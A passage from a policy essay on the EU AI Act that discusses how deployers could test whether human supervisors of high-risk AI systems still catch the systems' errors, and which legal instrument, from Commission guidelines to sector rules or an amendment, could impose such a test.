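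A less arbitrary way to choose the number would be to use the vendor's own assumption about what share of errors human reviewers will catch. A vendor that relies on human review to make its system safe must have some idea of this figure. The law could require the vendor to state it in the instructions for use, and the deployer to check that its supervisors still reach it. A vendor that assumed reviewers would catch four in five errors would set a demanding standard for its customers. If it assumed two in five to please them, it would have to show that the system was acceptably safe with such weak review, perhaps by making the AI itself more accurate.

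Very high targets for catching errors are unrealistic. In Gan and Gan's illustration, catching 99 percent of errors without the intermediate checker takes more than six times the skill that the organisation keeps when it uses the checker. Where even one missed error in fifty is unacceptable, the law should require the organisation to delay the decision or add a second independent check, rather than set a standard of skill that nobody can meet.

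### When the AI is better than any reviewer

The most serious objection is that human competence may no longer be worth measuring in some tasks. The essay on the World Economic Forum's site notes that experts with doctorates answer about 65 percent of the questions correctly in GPQA, a test in physics, chemistry and biology, while the leading model in 2026 scores about 94 percent, though its author concedes that the comparison is imperfect. Still, a law that required such experts to prove they can overrule the model could do harm.

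Suppose an AI system gets 940 of 1,000 cases right. Its supervisor rejects half of the 60 errors, but also 5 percent of the correct results, which is 47 cases. If her rejections are final, and she always replaces a wrong result with the right one, there will be 77 errors (30 she missed and 47 she introduced), compared with 60 without her.

The result changes if her rejection only triggers a slower second review. If that review settles each of the 77 rejected cases correctly, 30 errors remain, half as many as the AI made alone. She is therefore useful even though she is much worse than the AI on average, provided that she can recognise some of its mistakes and the organisation does not treat her rejections as final. A test should measure how well she recognises those mistakes, not whether she outperforms the AI.

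Average accuracy also does not show the failures that human supervisors are there to catch. A benefits system might decide far more claims correctly than any caseworker and still apply last year's lodger rule to every household with a lodger, because the vendor's update is late. Or the file may be wrong, and a caseworker who phones the claimant learns that the lodger left in March. A better model does not fix either problem unless someone gives it the new rule or the missing fact.

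In some tasks, though, no human will be able to recognise the AI's errors, and the objection succeeds. A minimum practice requirement would waste the supervisors' time, and they would simply fail an unaided test. Legislators would have to either prohibit the use of AI for these tasks or rely on other safeguards. Outcome audits could be one such safeguard, since a biopsy, for example, confirms or refutes a diagnosis even if no doctor could have made it. The law should not keep requiring a competent supervisor when everyone involved knows that there is no such person.

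### Which instrument could carry the rule?

Five instruments are available, and the ones that could come soonest are the ones that bind deployers least.

| Instrument | Who adopts it | When | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template for the monitoring plan under Article 72 | European Commission | By 2 September 2027 | Guidance for vendors, not binding |
| Standard on human oversight (prEN 18229-3) | CEN and CENELEC, after which the Commission can cite it | Perhaps mid-2027 | Voluntary for vendors, with a presumption of compliance |
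| Guidelines on Article 26 | European Commission | On its plans for 2026 | Guidance for deployers and authorities, not binding |
| Sector rules | EU legislators, national parliaments or ministries | At any time | Binding within the sector |
| Amendment of the AI Act | Parliament and Council, on a proposal from the Commission | Probably after the high-risk duties start in December 2027 | Binding on all deployers of high-risk systems |

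The monitoring template is the weakest place to put a competence measure, because it is written for vendors and covers whole systems. Adding a heading for the supervisors' catch rate would at most lead vendors to ask their customers for the figure.

The standard is voluntary, but it could have binding effects. If it required vendors to state in their instructions how often supervisors should take an unaided test, and what result they need, Article 26(1) would oblige the agency to follow those instructions. A technical committee could thereby create a duty for thousands of public bodies that have never heard of it. This may be the fastest route to a binding measure, but it is unattractive because vendors sit on such committees and elected legislators have so far declined to write the duty themselves. The public bodies that would have to find the staff time should at least have a chance to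 comment on the requirement.

Guidelines on Article 26 are the best place to set out the general duty. The Commission could explain that a deployer whose supervisors no longer do the underlying work should choose a measure of their unaided ability, apply it at regular intervals and remove anyone who fails from the role until they pass. It could give the 20-error test as an example. This would only spell out what Article 26(2) already implies, so it would not need a vote in Parliament. The guidelines could not impose a pass mark. A court would be free to ignore one, and could cite Article 26(3), which leaves deployers to organise their own resources, as a reason for doing so.

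Guidelines that encourage "appropriate opportunities for practice" would leave the Commission unable to tell whether anyone had taken the advice, as the FAA was in 2016. Asking deployers to record one number a year would burden them less than a detailed training curriculum and be far more informative.

Numerical measures of competence belong in sector rules. A social affairs ministry knows what a caseworker does, has decided appeals with settled answers that it could use as test cases, and can often instruct its own agencies. It could require each caseworker to decide ten claims a month unaided, then change the figure after two years if it proved too high or too low. Health and transport regulators already write rules of this kind, and could begin by deciding whether work done with AI counts towards their existing minimums. Coverage would be uneven, however. One member state might test its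 caseworkers every year while another never did, and recruitment has no sector regulator to write such rules.

Amending the Act would close those gaps, but an amendment is unlikely soon. The 2026 reform was meant to reduce burdens, and it went from proposal to law in about eight months because a deadline was approaching. Legislators who had just declined to guarantee anyone's level of AI literacy are unlikely to make an examination compulsory soon afterwards. The general evaluation that the Act, as adopted in 2024, scheduled for August 2029 would be a more natural occasion to consider one. By then, supervisors at some deployers will have been approving recommendations for two years or longer, and the Commission could ask those deployers what share of deliberately planted errors their supervisors still catch.
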